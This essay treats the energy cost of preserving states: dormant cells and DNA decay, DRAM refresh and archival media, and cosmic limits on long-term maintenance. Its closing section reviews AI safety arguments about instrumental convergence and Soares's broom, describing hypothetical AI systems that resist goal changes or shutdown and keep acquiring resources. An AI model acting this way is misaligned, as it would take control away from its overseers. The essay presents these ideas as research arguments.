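Biologists call this state cryptobiosis. Enzymes need liquid water to work, and ions need it to move. Once the water has frozen or dried up, the cell has no ion leaks to pump against and cannot use fuel. Its molecules stay in place because every reaction that would change them has to cross an energy barrier. A dried tardigrade is in this sense a passive memory of a living one, and its revival shows that an animal's whole structure can survive for decades without a supply of free energy.

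Damage still builds up, because a shut-down cell cannot repair it. LaRowe and Amend report that in spores and other inactive cells, amino acids and sugars still change shape, bases drop off DNA, and some molecules lose their nitrogen-containing groups. All of these reactions slow in the cold. Extrapolating Lindahl and Nyberg's measurements to −10 degrees Celsius gives a rate of purine loss about 8000 times lower. At that rate, a gene a thousand base pairs long would lose its first purine after about 9000 years on average, and about five after 46,000 years. These estimates are rough, because the measurements used DNA dissolved in water, and drying or freezing should slow the loss further.

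An organism can survive the loss of a few DNA bases. Each strand of DNA has the information needed to rebuild the other, so a revived cell can repair the damage unless both strands are damaged in the same place. Spores start repairing their DNA when they germinate. Dormancy therefore combines passive holding with one large repair at the end, and it works as long as the cell can repair the accumulated damage.

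Cold does little to reduce damage from natural radiation. Ordinary soil and rock deliver roughly a thousandth of a gray per year, where one gray is one joule of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram. A dose of about 2000 grays kills nine out of ten bacterial spores, and soil would take about two million years to deliver it. After ten million years, about one spore in 100,000 would still be alive. A cell that repairs damage as it occurs has, in principle, more than enough power to keep up, because the median seafloor cell uses about thirty million times as much power as the radiation deposits in it.

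### Slow repair compared with shutdown

Ordinary cells soon die without a source of energy. *ATP Is a Major Determinant of Phototrophic Bacterial Longevity in Growth Arrest* describes an experiment with *Rhodopseudomonas palustris*, a bacterium that can get energy from light. Cells that had stopped growing survived in the dark for six to ten days, then ran out of ATP and died. Those kept in the light were still fully viable after 60 days and continued to make proteins at a low rate, while the cells in the dark had stopped making them.

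Bacteria can also adjust how much power they need. *E. coli* cells that had grown slowly before starvation survived longer than those that had grown quickly, because they needed less maintenance. *Extreme slow growth as alternative strategy to survive deep starvation in bacteria* reports that *Bacillus subtilis* cells that could not form spores survived by growing extremely slowly, even in a liquid with no added nutrients.

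None of these experiments compares slow repair with a proper shutdown, such as forming a spore. A cell that loses power while still wet and leaky is very different from a spore, which has already dried out its core and packed its DNA with protective proteins. Over months or years, a spore has a clear advantage over an active cell because it needs no fuel and has little to repair.

The best evidence that cells survive longer by repairing their DNA than by lying dormant comes from permafrost. In 2004 Eske Willerslev and colleagues compared bacterial DNA from frozen soils of different ages. DNA from actinobacteria that don't form spores lasted longer than DNA from spore-forming groups, even though spores are tougher cells. In 2007 Sarah Stewart Johnson and colleagues studied samples up to about half a million years old and found long stretches of intact DNA, along with carbon dioxide given off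 by living cells. They concluded that over such periods, cells with a slow metabolism and DNA repair outlast dormant ones.

At −10 degrees Celsius, the extrapolated rate of decay would remove nearly 60 purines from each gene over half a million years. Long intact stretches of DNA would then be very unlikely unless something had repaired them or the ice had slowed decay much more than the extrapolation predicts. The evidence for repair is still indirect, because nobody can watch a cell mend its DNA over thousands of years, and contamination with younger cells is a constant risk.

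Slow repair also requires conditions that many frozen places lack. Permafrost a few degrees below freezing contains thin films of salty water in which cells can still take in food and get rid of waste. In much colder or drier places, cells can't do either, so they can only shut down. Chemical decay is also slower there, so a shut-down cell should last longer, until radiation becomes the main limit on its survival.

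## Computer memory and archives in use

The main memory of nearly every computer is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which a controller has to refresh many times a second to preserve its data. Disks, flash drives and tapes keep their data without this refreshing, even with the power off.

### How a DRAM cell stores and loses a bit

A DRAM cell consists of a capacitor, which holds charge, and a transistor, which works as a switch. Usually, a charged capacitor means 1 and an empty one means 0. A typical capacitor of about 10 femtofarads (10^-14 farads), charged to 1.1 volts, holds the charge of nearly 70,000 electrons.

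To read the cell, the chip turns on the switch, which connects the capacitor to a long wire called a bitline. The wire starts at half the full voltage, and the cell pulls it slightly up or down. An amplifier at the end of the wire detects this change and drives the wire to full voltage or to zero. Because the switch is still on, this also refills or empties the capacitor. To refresh a cell, the chip reads it this way but doesn't output the result. If too much charge has already leaked away, the amplifier writes the wrong value back.

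Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025), in *ColumnDisturb*, report that most of the charge escapes into the silicon under the transistor, so charged cells lose their data much more often than empty ones. Cells keep a bit for anything from milliseconds to many hours, with most near the long end. *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017) describes tests of seven memory modules at 45 degrees Celsius. Even in the worst module, fewer than 0.001 per cent of cells lost their data within 3 seconds. In a 16-gigabyte module, that could still be more than a million cells, so the weakest cells determine how often the memory needs refreshing.

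DRAM cells leak charge more slowly when they are cold. In 2008 J. Alex Halderman and colleagues cooled memory modules to about −50 °C and cut the power, and after ten minutes fewer than 1 per cent of the bits had decayed.

The current memory standard, DDR5, requires the controller to refresh every cell every 32 milliseconds, or every 16 milliseconds above 85 degrees. The previous standard, DDR4, allows 64 milliseconds. According to Micron's *16Gb DDR5 SDRAM Addendum* (2025), the controller spreads the refreshes over 8192 commands, one every 3.9 microseconds. Micron's 16-gigabit chip has about two million rows of cells, so each command must refresh 256 rows.

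A DRAM chip cannot read or write a bank while it refreshes rows in that bank. *Rethinking the Producer-Consumer Relationship in Modern DRAM-Based Systems* (2024) found that refresh takes up to 7.56 per cent of the time in 16-gigabit DDR5 chips, compared with a median of 0.43 per cent in old 128-megabit chips. Capacity has grown much faster than the speed of refreshing a row.

### How much power refresh takes

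Data sheets list the current a chip draws when idle and when refreshing continuously, so they allow a rough estimate of refresh power. The current limits in Micron's *16Gb DDR5 SDRAM Die Rev D* (2023) imply that a chip uses 411 milliwatts more while refreshing than while idle. If it refreshes for 7.56 per cent of the time, refresh adds an average of 31 milliwatts to the 147 milliwatts the idle chip otherwise uses. Refresh is then about 17 per cent of the total when the chip is idle and about 6 per cent when it is reading continuously. For the older chip in Micron's *16Gb DDR5 SDRAM Die Rev A* (2021), the idle share is about 11 per cent. All these figures are based on worst-case current limits, and typical chips draw less.

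High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks DRAM chips beside a processor and connects them through thousands of wires, uses most of its power to move data when it is busy. In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured 36 stacks of an older generation, HBM2. On average, a stack drew 273 milliamps when idle, 697 when refreshing continuously and 2881 when reading. If refresh takes a tenth of the time, it accounts for about 13 per cent of the current in an idle stack and less than 2 per cent in one that is reading continuously. Olgun and colleagues also tested three Nvidia H200 graphics processors, in which newer HBM drew up to 248 watts, about 35 per cent of each processor's power budget.

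### Refreshing weak cells more often than strong ones

In 2012 Jamie Liu, Onur Mutlu and colleagues projected that refresh would take almost half the energy of a future 64-gigabit chip if nothing changed. Their remedy, RAIDR, refreshes each row only as often as its weakest cell requires. The controller sorts rows into groups by retention time and records the weak ones in a Bloom filter, a compact list that sometimes includes a strong row by mistake, which wastes a little energy, but never omits a weak one, so no data is lost. Nearly all rows could wait 256 milliseconds between refreshes instead of 64, which eliminated about three quarters of refreshes.

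RAIDR depends on knowing every row's retention time. Mutlu (2023), in *Retrospective*, describes two obstacles his group later found in real chips. A cell's retention time depends on the data in nearby cells, and some cells switch unpredictably between holding charge well and holding it badly. Both mean that a cell can pass a test and fail later.

Later designs tried to tolerate this. AVATAR (2015) moves a row to faster refresh when error correction finds a fault in it. REAPER (2017) finds cells likely to fail by testing them under harsher conditions than in normal use, such as longer intervals between refreshes. A more recent proposal lets DRAM chips manage their own refresh, which Mutlu considers a more efficient way to implement RAIDR.

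Yüksel and colleagues found that opening a row can also make cells in other rows lose charge faster, because it changes the voltage on bitlines the rows share. Repeatedly opening one row, or keeping it open, can affect cells in as many as 3072 rows. In one DDR4 module this flipped bits within 63.6 milliseconds, just inside the 64-millisecond refresh window. Rows refreshed less often are more vulnerable, and in simulations the effect could eliminate RAIDR's savings. Refreshing the whole memory fast enough to prevent these flips would reduce a computer's throughput by 42 per cent and increase its energy use by 68 per cent. Refreshing only the rows at risk would avoid about 70 per cent of both penalties.

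### Static RAM, flash and magnetic disk

Static RAM, the fast memory on processor chips, holds a bit in a loop of two circuits that each keep the other in its present state, like the flip-flop Landauer described. It needs no refresh, but current constantly leaks through its transistors. The power supply creates the barrier between 0 and 1, so the data usually disappear within about a second after the power is switched off.

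Flash memory traps electrons in a layer surrounded by insulator. An electron needs about 3.1 electronvolts, or 120 kT at room temperature, to climb over the insulator's barrier. With an attempt time of a nanosecond, the barrier law would give a lifetime of about 10^35 years. Real cells lose charge much sooner because electrons tunnel through the insulator, which is only a few nanometres thick, or hop between defects in it. Writing forces electrons through the insulator at high voltage and creates more defects, so worn cells leak faster. Flash cells can keep data for ten years or more, but the industry standard requires a consumer drive at the end of its rated life to keep data unpowered for only one year at 30 degrees, and a data-centre drive for three months at 40 degrees.

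A magnetic disk stores each bit in the magnetisation of a group of tiny grains. Each grain's atomic structure makes it easier to magnetise along one line than across it. Reversing the magnetisation along that line requires crossing an energy barrier, which takes no power to maintain.

| Memory | What holds the bit | Typical time without power | Maintenance when powered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static RAM | A powered loop of transistors | About a second or less | Constant supply current |
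| DRAM | A transistor switch | Milliseconds to hours, depending on the cell | Refresh every 32 milliseconds |
| Flash | Insulator around trapped charge | A year or less when worn, ten or more when new | Occasional rewriting |
| Magnetic disk | The preferred direction of each grain | Ten years or more by design | None for the bits themselves |

Legtchenko, Stefanovici and colleagues argue in *Managed-Retention Memory* (2025) that the usual division of memory into volatile and non-volatile is misleading, because retention time varies continuously across technologies. Longer retention generally means slower writing, more energy per write or fewer writes before the cell wears out. *OpenGCRAM* (2025) found a similar trade-off in simulations of gain cells, which store charge somewhat like DRAM. Making the write transistor harder to turn on lengthened retention but slowed writing and reading.

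A barrier that stops heat from changing a bit also resists deliberate writing, unless the device can lower it during a write. With an attempt time of a nanosecond, an average lifetime of one hour needs a barrier of 29 kT, and ten years needs 40 kT. Legtchenko and colleagues therefore propose memories that keep data for only hours or days. Their example is memory for the weights of an AI model. Processors read these weights constantly but rarely rewrite them, and permanent storage elsewhere also holds a copy. Such a memory would avoid DRAM's constant refresh without the slow writing needed for ten-year retention.

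### The limit on shrinking magnetic grains

The energy barrier that holds a grain's magnetisation is K × V, where V is the grain's volume and K is the energy per unit volume needed to turn the magnetisation away from its preferred line. For conventional disk alloys, K is about 300,000 joules per cubic metre, so a barrier of 60 kT needs a cubic grain about 9.4 nanometres across. Halving the grain's width divides its volume by eight, which leaves a barrier of 7.5 kT and a lifetime of about two microseconds. Below a certain size, called the superparamagnetic limit, heat reverses a grain too often for it to store anything.

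Storing each bit in fewer grains would allow larger grains, but their irregular edges would blur the boundaries between bits. A material with a higher K allows smaller grains but needs a stronger magnetic field to write. That field is limited because the iron-cobalt tip of a write head can only be magnetised so strongly. Engineers therefore have to balance grain size, stability and ease of writing.

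Heat-assisted recording relaxes this limit by lowering the barrier only during writing. It uses an iron-platinum alloy with a K up to about twenty times that of conventional alloys, which in principle allows stable grains about 3.3 nanometres across. A laser heats a small spot to more than 400 degrees for about a nanosecond, and while the spot is hot a moderate field can set its magnetisation. The barrier returns as the spot cools. Seagate sells disks that work this way.

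### A 16-gigabyte module compared with the thermodynamic minimum

A 16-gigabyte module has eight of the Micron chips and stores about 1.4 × 10^11 bits. At 31 milliwatts per chip, refresh takes 0.25 watts. This is 5.8 × 10^-14 joules per bit every 32 milliseconds, or 14 million kT at room temperature.

Tanabe's result suggests that holding a bit takes at least about 3 kT of energy in the average time between flips. If we replace that time with DRAM's retention time, taken as 3 seconds, the minimum for the whole module is 5.7 × 10^-10 watts. Refresh uses about 440 million times as much power. With the official retention time of 32 milliseconds, the minimum rises to 5.3 × 10^-8 watts and the ratio falls to about 5 million.

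This minimum is only a point of comparison, because charge leaks steadily out of a DRAM cell, while Tanabe's bits flip at random in both directions. To divide the larger gap into three parts, we assume that a charged cell loses a quarter of its charge in 3 seconds and that half the cells are charged. Replacing the lost charge then takes about 370,000 kT per bit, averaged over all cells.

| Reason for the extra energy | Factor |
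|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of electrons hold each bit, and many leak away | 120,000 |
| Refresh comes every 32 milliseconds instead of every 3 seconds | 94 |
| Each refresh charges long wires and runs other circuits, besides replacing lost charge | 38 |

These factors multiply to roughly 430 million. The last factor comes largely from the bitlines. If a bitline and its cell have a combined capacitance of 40 femtofarads, driving the bitline from half to full voltage takes 5.8 million kT from the supply, about 40 per cent of the energy per refresh.

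These charges are larger than thermal noise alone requires. With the same capacitances, a cell shifts its bitline's voltage by about 140 millivolts, while heat makes that voltage fluctuate by about 0.3 millivolts. The signal has to be large mainly because the transistors in an amplifier never match exactly, so the amplifier could misread a small signal. The amplifier also has to be fast. Slow refreshes brought the Perugia cantilever close to its theoretical minimum, but a DRAM chip takes only 32 to 35 nanoseconds to refresh a row, according to *Understanding RowHammer Under Reduced Refresh Latency* (2025).

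Accuracy adds little to the minimum energy. In *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020), Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues studied memories whose control signals are the same forwards and backwards in time, as ordinary clock pulses are. They showed that erasing a random bit in such a memory with error probability ε takes at least about ½ ln(1/ε) kT. For DRAM, at 10^-22 errors per write, they give 66 kT, but their formula gives about 25 kT. Both figures are tiny beside 14 million kT. The limit applies to erasing bits and not to refresh, which leaves each value unchanged.

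The rest of the module uses still more power. In self-refresh, the mode used when a computer sleeps, Micron's current limits allow the eight chips to draw up to 1.6 watts, more than six times the estimate for refresh alone.

### Memory errors in service, and scrubbing

Because refresh cannot correct errors, servers store extra check bits, typically eight for every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two. Scrubbing reads through the whole memory, corrects any single-bit errors and writes the corrected data back before a second error can occur in the same word.

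DDR5 chips can do part of this themselves, using check bits inside the chip. The standard recommends a full scrub every 24 hours, and in that time refresh restores each row 2.7 million times. Scrubbing a 16-gigabit chip once a day means checking about 1550 blocks of 128 bits per second, which takes very little power compared with refresh.

If errors were isolated and random, even an occasional scrub would be enough. Suppose a 16-gigabyte module suffers a dozen random flips a year. Without scrubbing, the chance of two flips in the same 64-bit word within a year is about 3 in 100 million.

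Errors in real memories are far more concentrated. In 2009 Bianca Schroeder, Eduardo Pinheiro and Wolf-Dietrich Weber published a study of memory errors in Google's servers over two and a half years. About 8 per cent of modules had at least one correctable error per year, and a fifth of the affected modules accounted for more than 90 per cent of the errors. About 0.2 per cent of modules had an uncorrectable error each year, tens of thousands of times the rate in the random-flip example. Schroeder and colleagues concluded that most errors probably came from faulty hardware rather than isolated events such as radiation strikes.

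In 2012 Vilas Sridharan and Dean Liberty reported similar results from the Jaguar supercomputer. About 70 per cent of the faults kept producing errors. A scrub can correct the data in a damaged cell, but the cell will fail again, so a lasting repair requires replacing the cell or the module. Sridharan and Liberty found that a stronger code that can survive the failure of a whole chip reduced failures from uncorrected errors 42-fold compared with the usual code. *Cerberus* (2026) reports that errors in DDR5 often come in clusters of up to 16 bits in a single access, and that some arise in circuits that the chip's internal correction does not cover.

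Disks need scrubbing as well, since damage to a rarely used file may otherwise go unnoticed for years. Lakshmi Bairavasundaram and colleagues studied 1.53 million disks over 32 months and reported in 2007 that 3.45 per cent had developed unreadable sectors. Scrubbing found more than 60 per cent of these errors. Early detection helps because the system can rebuild a lost sector from other disks only if they are still intact.

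### Tape, glass and DNA

Magnetic tape is the usual medium for large archives. Manufacturers generally rate a cartridge for up to 30 years in a cool, dry room. The magnetic particles can stay magnetized for longer, but the plastic and the binder that holds the particles to it slowly break down. Some modern tapes use barium ferrite, which is already an oxide and so does not rust. Tests at high temperature suggest that these tapes could last more than 50 years, but nobody has yet stored one for that long.

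Lasers can write data inside glass as tiny changes in its structure. In 2014 Peter Kazansky's group in Southampton heated such marks in fused quartz and measured how fast they faded. The group extrapolated with the barrier law and got a lifetime of about 3 × 10^20 years at room temperature and 13.8 billion years at 190 degrees. These figures imply a barrier of about 1.8 electronvolts, or 70 kT at room temperature. The extrapolation assumes that the same process dominates at high and low temperatures. A different process with a lower barrier might be too slow to notice in a short furnace test, yet greatly shorten the lifetime at room temperature.

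A 2026 paper in *Nature* from Microsoft's Project Silica describes a square of glass 12 centimetres wide and 2 millimetres thick that can hold 4.8 terabytes. Ageing tests on a cheaper borosilicate glass suggest a lifetime of more than 10,000 years. Writing a bit takes about 10 nanojoules of laser energy, as much as refreshing a bit in the DRAM module for an hour and a half, but the glass then uses no energy to keep it.

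DNA can hold data in the order of its bases. In 2015 Robert Grass and colleagues in Zurich sealed DNA inside glass particles, kept it at 70 degrees for a week and recovered the stored text without error. They needed error correction to do this because some strands were damaged or missing. They calculated that the week was equivalent to about 2000 years at typical temperatures in central Europe, and that DNA stored at −18 degrees could last more than two million years.

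Fossils provide a separate test of how long DNA lasts. Morten Allentoft and colleagues dated 158 bones of moa, extinct birds from New Zealand, and in 2012 estimated a half-life of 521 years for a stretch of 242 base pairs at about 13 °C. In 2021 another team recovered DNA from mammoth teeth that were more than a million years old and had been preserved in permafrost. That DNA had broken into very short fragments, so an archive relying on DNA in this condition would need many overlapping copies.

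### Checking, copying and replacing equipment

An archive may need upkeep even when its medium uses no power, because someone has to check the copies and replace damaged ones. Suppose a file has two copies, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being damaged per year. With yearly checks, the chance of losing both before a repair is about 1 in 10,000 per year. With monthly checks, it falls to about 1 in 120,000. Two copies in the same building are less safe, because a fire could destroy both.

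Reading a medium too often can wear it out, and every repair takes energy and working equipment. An archive on spinning disks can check its data easily, but keeping the disks spinning takes power. If a 20-terabyte disk draws 6 watts, a petabyte on fifty disks uses 300 watts, or about 26 megawatt-hours in ten years. This power keeps the disks ready to read. The magnetic grains would hold the data just as well with the disks switched off. The disks also wear out, and the storage company Backblaze reported that about 1.6 per cent of its disks failed in 2024.

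Tapes on a shelf draw no power, but they depend on drives that may go out of production long before the tapes decay. The most common format, LTO, gets a new generation every few years, and tenth-generation drives, introduced in 2025, cannot read older cartridges. An archive therefore has to keep old drives working or copy its data to newer tapes. If it copies every ten years, it rewrites the data ten times in a century, even if the original tapes could have lasted fifty years.

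This dependence on equipment matters more for longer-lived media. Data in glass could outlast every machine able to read them, so a future reader would need instructions for building another. The BBC's Domesday Project recorded a survey of British life on special laser discs in 1986, but few working players remained by the early 2000s. Specialists had to recover the contents and write software that imitated the original computer. The Domesday Book of 1086, written in ink on parchment, needs no special equipment to read.

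## Projections over cosmic time: how long any state can be held

Holding a state at constant power for unlimited time takes unlimited free energy, however small the power. If the supply is finite, the holding has to end unless the power keeps falling fast enough. If the power falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the elapsed time, each tenfold increase in t uses as much energy as the last, so the total grows without limit. If it falls as 1/t^1.1, the total stays finite.

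### Dyson's argument

The physicist Freeman Dyson asked in *Time without end* (1979) whether life could meet this condition in a universe that expands and cools forever. He assumed that a creature could be rebuilt with all its energies scaled down. In surroundings at half the temperature, the copy would live exactly the same life at half the speed. Each moment of its life would produce the same entropy, and so half the heat. The power it needs is therefore proportional to the square of the temperature T:

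power = k f Q T²

Q is the entropy produced per moment of consciousness, and fT is the number of moments per second. A person gives off about 200 watts at 300 kelvin, so if a moment lasts a second, Q is about 10^23 bits. For the whole human species, Q is about 10^33 bits.

Cooling alone does not solve the problem, because the creature must also get rid of its heat. Dyson showed that a radiator containing N electrons can radiate at most a power proportional to NT³, which falls faster with temperature than the creature's heat production does. A species like ours with as many electrons as the Earth's biosphere therefore could not live continuously below about 10^-21 kelvin, and this minimum temperature sets a minimum power.

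Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the creature is active only part of the time but radiates heat all the time. If the active fraction falls in proportion to T, the average power is proportional to T³ and the number of moments per second to T². If T falls as t^-p, the total number of moments is infinite when p is at most 1/2, and the total energy is finite when p is more than 1/3.

Dyson's example uses p = 3/8. When the universe is ten thousand times its present age, life would run at about 9.5 kelvin and be awake 3 per cent of the time. It would already have used 68 per cent of all the energy it would ever need. A species as complex as ours would need about 6 × 10^30 joules in total, as much as the Sun gives off in a few hours.

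The integrals can be calculated, but the scaling rule is speculative, and Dyson said that no experiment could yet test it. The rule also requires consciousness to depend on structure rather than on a particular material. If life needs warm liquid water, its power use cannot fall, and it will end when its fuel runs out.

Preserving an inanimate object forever on a finite energy supply requires only that the total energy spent on repairs be finite, because the object has no experience to sustain. The minimum repair power is proportional to the temperature times the fault rate, with a further factor that depends on the required reliability. In Dyson's universe, the background temperature eventually falls as 1/t. If faults occurred at a constant rate, the total repair energy would therefore grow without limit, though only as the logarithm of time. A finite supply could suffice only if faults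 also became rarer.

### A universe with a minimum temperature

Dyson wrote before astronomers discovered in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a fixed energy density of empty space. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman, 2000) works out how this affects his scheme. Every observer is surrounded by a horizon, about 18 billion light years away, from beyond which no new signal can arrive. The horizon also gives empty space a constant temperature. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) puts this temperature at 2.67 × 10^-30 kelvin and calculates that the radiation left over from the Big Bang will cool to it in about 1.4 trillion years.

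A radiator cannot cool below this temperature without a refrigerator, and running the refrigerator uses more free energy than the lower temperature saves. The horizon's radiation cannot serve as fuel either. Each moment of life therefore takes energy of at least kQ times the minimum temperature, however long life sleeps between moments. Dyson's 6 × 10^30 joules would last our species about 10^50 moments.

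The same limit applies to repairs. At the minimum temperature, the mass-energy of one kilogram of matter could power at most 3.5 × 10^69 erasures of a random bit. If faults never stop, repairs eventually use up any finite store of energy. Only a state that is already the equilibrium needs no repairs.

This limit is calculated from well-established theories, but nobody has detected radiation from the cosmic horizon. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson accepted that his scheme does not work if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating.

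Krauss and Starkman also argued that the scheme fails even without acceleration. A hibernating society needs an alarm clock, and any clock with a finite number of parts will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. They gave no failure rate. If only heat caused failures, cooling might make them rare enough to give the clock some chance of running forever, but quantum failures continue at any temperature. Krauss and Starkman also objected that life would eventually lose thermal contact with the fading background radiation, and that a finite memory has to erase old data to make room for new. Dyson replied that his main argument still holds if life works like an analog computer instead of a digital one. That dispute remains speculative, because it depends on what kind of physical system can be conscious. In a later paper, *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman argued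 that acceleration also limits the total information that any civilisation can store and process.

Whether the minimum temperature is permanent depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) combined a large survey of galaxies and quasars with other data. The combined data fitted dark energy that changes over time better than a cosmological constant, at a significance of 2.7σ, or 3.2σ when data from exploding stars were included. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 3.2σ result about once in 700 trials, and physicists usually want 5σ before they claim a discovery.

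The expansion is still accelerating, as Lea (2026) reports in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*. If dark energy faded to nothing, the minimum temperature would disappear and Dyson's arithmetic would apply again, as would the other objections to it. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and end in a Big Crunch. The universe would then heat up, and Dyson found that in that case no choice of temperature would give life unlimited moments for a finite amount of energy.

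### Solids that flow

Passive holding avoids the energy problem, and at very low temperatures thermal kicks almost never carry an atom over a barrier. Atoms can still tunnel through, however, and cooling does not stop them. Dyson estimated the time this takes as

lifetime = vibration period × exp(S), with S = d√(8MU)/ħ

where M is the mass of the atom, U the height of the barrier, d its thickness and ħ the reduced Planck constant. For an iron atom he took a height of about 1.4 electronvolts and a thickness of 0.05 nanometres. S is then about 200 and the lifetime about 10^65 years. Over such times a rock behaves like a liquid and flows into a sphere under its own gravity.

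The physics is standard, but the result is very sensitive to the inputs. Doubling the barrier's thickness raises the lifetime to about 10^152 years. Carbon atoms are lighter and would move after only about 10^19 years with Dyson's barrier, although the barriers in diamond are much higher. The figure of 10^65 years is therefore a rough guide and not a prediction for any particular material.

Sandberg and colleagues note that larger and heavier bits are much less likely to tunnel. But the walls that hold such a bit in place are made of ordinary atoms, which move one at a time. Active repair could correct this with very little energy, because at Dyson's rate only one atom in a kilogram of iron moves out of place about every 10^40 years.

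Over far longer times, tunnelling also changes the atoms. Light nuclei fuse and heavy ones break up until all matter is iron, after about 10^1500 years. What happens next depends on the minimum mass of a black hole, which is unknown. On the assumption Dyson thought most likely, human-sized objects eventually collapse into black holes, while dust grains less than about a tenth of a millimetre across last forever.

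### Protons that may decay

Dyson assumed that protons are stable. Grand unified theories, which treat three of the basic forces as one, predict that they decay. To test this, physicists in Japan watch a tank of 50,000 tonnes of water, called Super-Kamiokande, for the flash of light that a decay would produce. Liu, Terada and colleagues (2026), in *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton*, analysed all its pure-water data from 1996 to 2020, equivalent to watching about 1.3 × 10^35 protons for a year. If protons lived for 10^34 years on average, about 13 would have decayed. The search found no sign of decay into a positron and an unseen particle, and put the lifetime for that route above 1.72 × 10^33 years. Earlier results from the same detector had ruled out the simplest unified theories, but more elaborate ones predict lifetimes too long for it to have detected a decay.

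Each of these limits on the proton's lifetime covers only one route of decay. *Search for proton decay via p → e⁺η and p → μ⁺η* (2024) gives a lower limit of 1.4 × 10^34 years for decay into a positron and an eta meson. In 2020 the same collaboration reported 2.4 × 10^34 years for decay into a positron and a neutral pion, the main route in the simplest theories. A limit that covers every route is much weaker, at about 10^29 years.

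If protons decay, the decay is persistent noise that no known barrier or cooling would slow. Assuming a lifetime of 10^34 years for both protons and the neutrons inside atoms, a kilogram of matter would lose one of these particles about every 17 million years. Repair would need new matter as well as free energy, and the spare matter would be decaying too. Stockpiling would help very little. Even a store of 10^72 protons and neutrons, roughly the number in the stars of a large supercluster of galaxies, would be down to its last one after about 166 lifetimes.

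| Event | Time in years | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Background radiation reaches its minimum temperature | 1.4 × 10^12 | Calculation, if dark energy is constant |
| Protons decay | Unknown, but over 10^34 for some routes | Measured limit; the decay itself is speculation |
| Solids flow like liquids | 10^65 | Rough calculation, if protons are stable |
| All matter turns to iron | 10^1500 | Rough calculation, if protons are stable |
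| Human-sized objects collapse into black holes | 10^(10^26) | Speculation about the smallest black hole |

### Whether it pays to wait for the cold

Sandberg and colleagues propose that an advanced civilisation should store its energy now, stay inactive, and use it when the universe is much colder. They call this aestivation, after animals that sleep through hot summers, and suggest it as a reason we see no aliens. By Landauer's principle, the energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. If the civilisation waited for the cosmic background to cool from 2.7 kelvin to its minimum, it could erase about 10^30 times as many bits per joule.

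The practical gain is expected to be smaller, because heat leaves a very cold object extremely slowly. At 10^-30 kelvin, a sphere the size of a supercluster would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the entropy of one bit. A more realistic working temperature is 10^-8 kelvin, which the cosmic background will reach in about 270 billion years. At that temperature, the gain is a factor of about 270 million.

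Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that this assumes the entropy has to go into the background radiation. The universe today is full of other places to put it. Suppose that a civilisation has a hot body and a cold one. An ideal engine running between them can power the erasures and put the entropy into the cold body, until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

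(S_max − S)/(k ln 2)

where S is the entropy of the two bodies at the start and S_max is their entropy at the end. The temperature of the background does not appear in the formula, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting. A joule becomes more valuable later only if the store can supply work but cannot absorb entropy, and most real stores can do both.

Waiting begins to pay once everything within reach has come to a single temperature. The only remaining source of free energy is then the difference between that matter and the background. If the matter has a constant heat capacity C and is x times as hot as the background, it can power

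C(x − 1 − ln x)/(k ln 2)

erasures. With matter at 300 kelvin and a background at 3 kelvin, the bracket is 94. With a background a thousand times colder, it is nearly 100,000. A civilisation that used the difference immediately, and again after each small drop in temperature, would get almost nothing beyond the first 94. Even then, Bennett and colleagues note, it could postpone the wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in a box and using that as a new cold body.

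Their calculation applies to repairs as well as to computing, so waiting does not reduce the resources a repair needs while other entropy sinks remain. The calculation assumes nearly perfect, reversible machines, and they leave open whether waiting would ever be worthwhile in a realistic expanding universe. Both sides are speculating about what civilisations would choose to do.

A calculation can be postponed for a trillion years, but maintenance cannot, because an object that has to survive that long suffers faults throughout. Whoever maintains it can record the faults on spare bits and erase those bits later, but must correct the object before too many faults accumulate.

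Cold surroundings reduce the energy needed for upkeep by making thermal faults rarer. Bennett and colleagues point out that this is a reason to keep a machine cold, but not necessarily to wait for a cold universe, because an ideal refrigerator can cool the machine now and the work it uses can be recovered later. A real refrigerator also has to pump out the heat that leaks in, and a colder universe would reduce that leak.

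## Arguments about AI systems with bounded or static goals

The maintainer of an object could be an AI system whose only goal is to keep a painting intact or an archive readable. This goal looks modest, but writers on AI safety disagree about whether a very capable system would pursue it modestly.

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to protect itself from harm, to stop anyone changing its goal, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). The idea is usually called instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists free energy as a resource that serves almost any goal and can be used for backups and protection, among other things. A system with a preservation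 goal would need both backups and protection.

Some hope that an AI system with a bounded goal would not keep acquiring resources without limit. A system that scores a point for every paperclip can always raise its score with more steel, but a system that scores one point if an object is safe and zero otherwise might stop acquiring resources once the object is safe, because it can never score more than one.

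### The full cauldron

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, explains why this hope may fail, using the broom from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse sets the broom to fill a cauldron. In Soares's version, the broom runs a program that searches possible actions for one with a high expected score, and the broom scores only if the cauldron is full.

Suppose the broom assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to the cauldron being full. Its expected score is 0.999, and one more pail might raise that to 0.9995, because the cauldron could have a leak or "full" could mean slightly above the brim. If nothing in the score counts against fetching another pail, the broom fetches it. It also has reason to prevent its own shutdown if it predicts that shutdown would lower the score. Although the goal is bounded, the broom can keep trying to make success more probable.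 Soares adds that a system with a bounded overall goal may contain parts that maximise something open-ended, such as the efficient use of memory.

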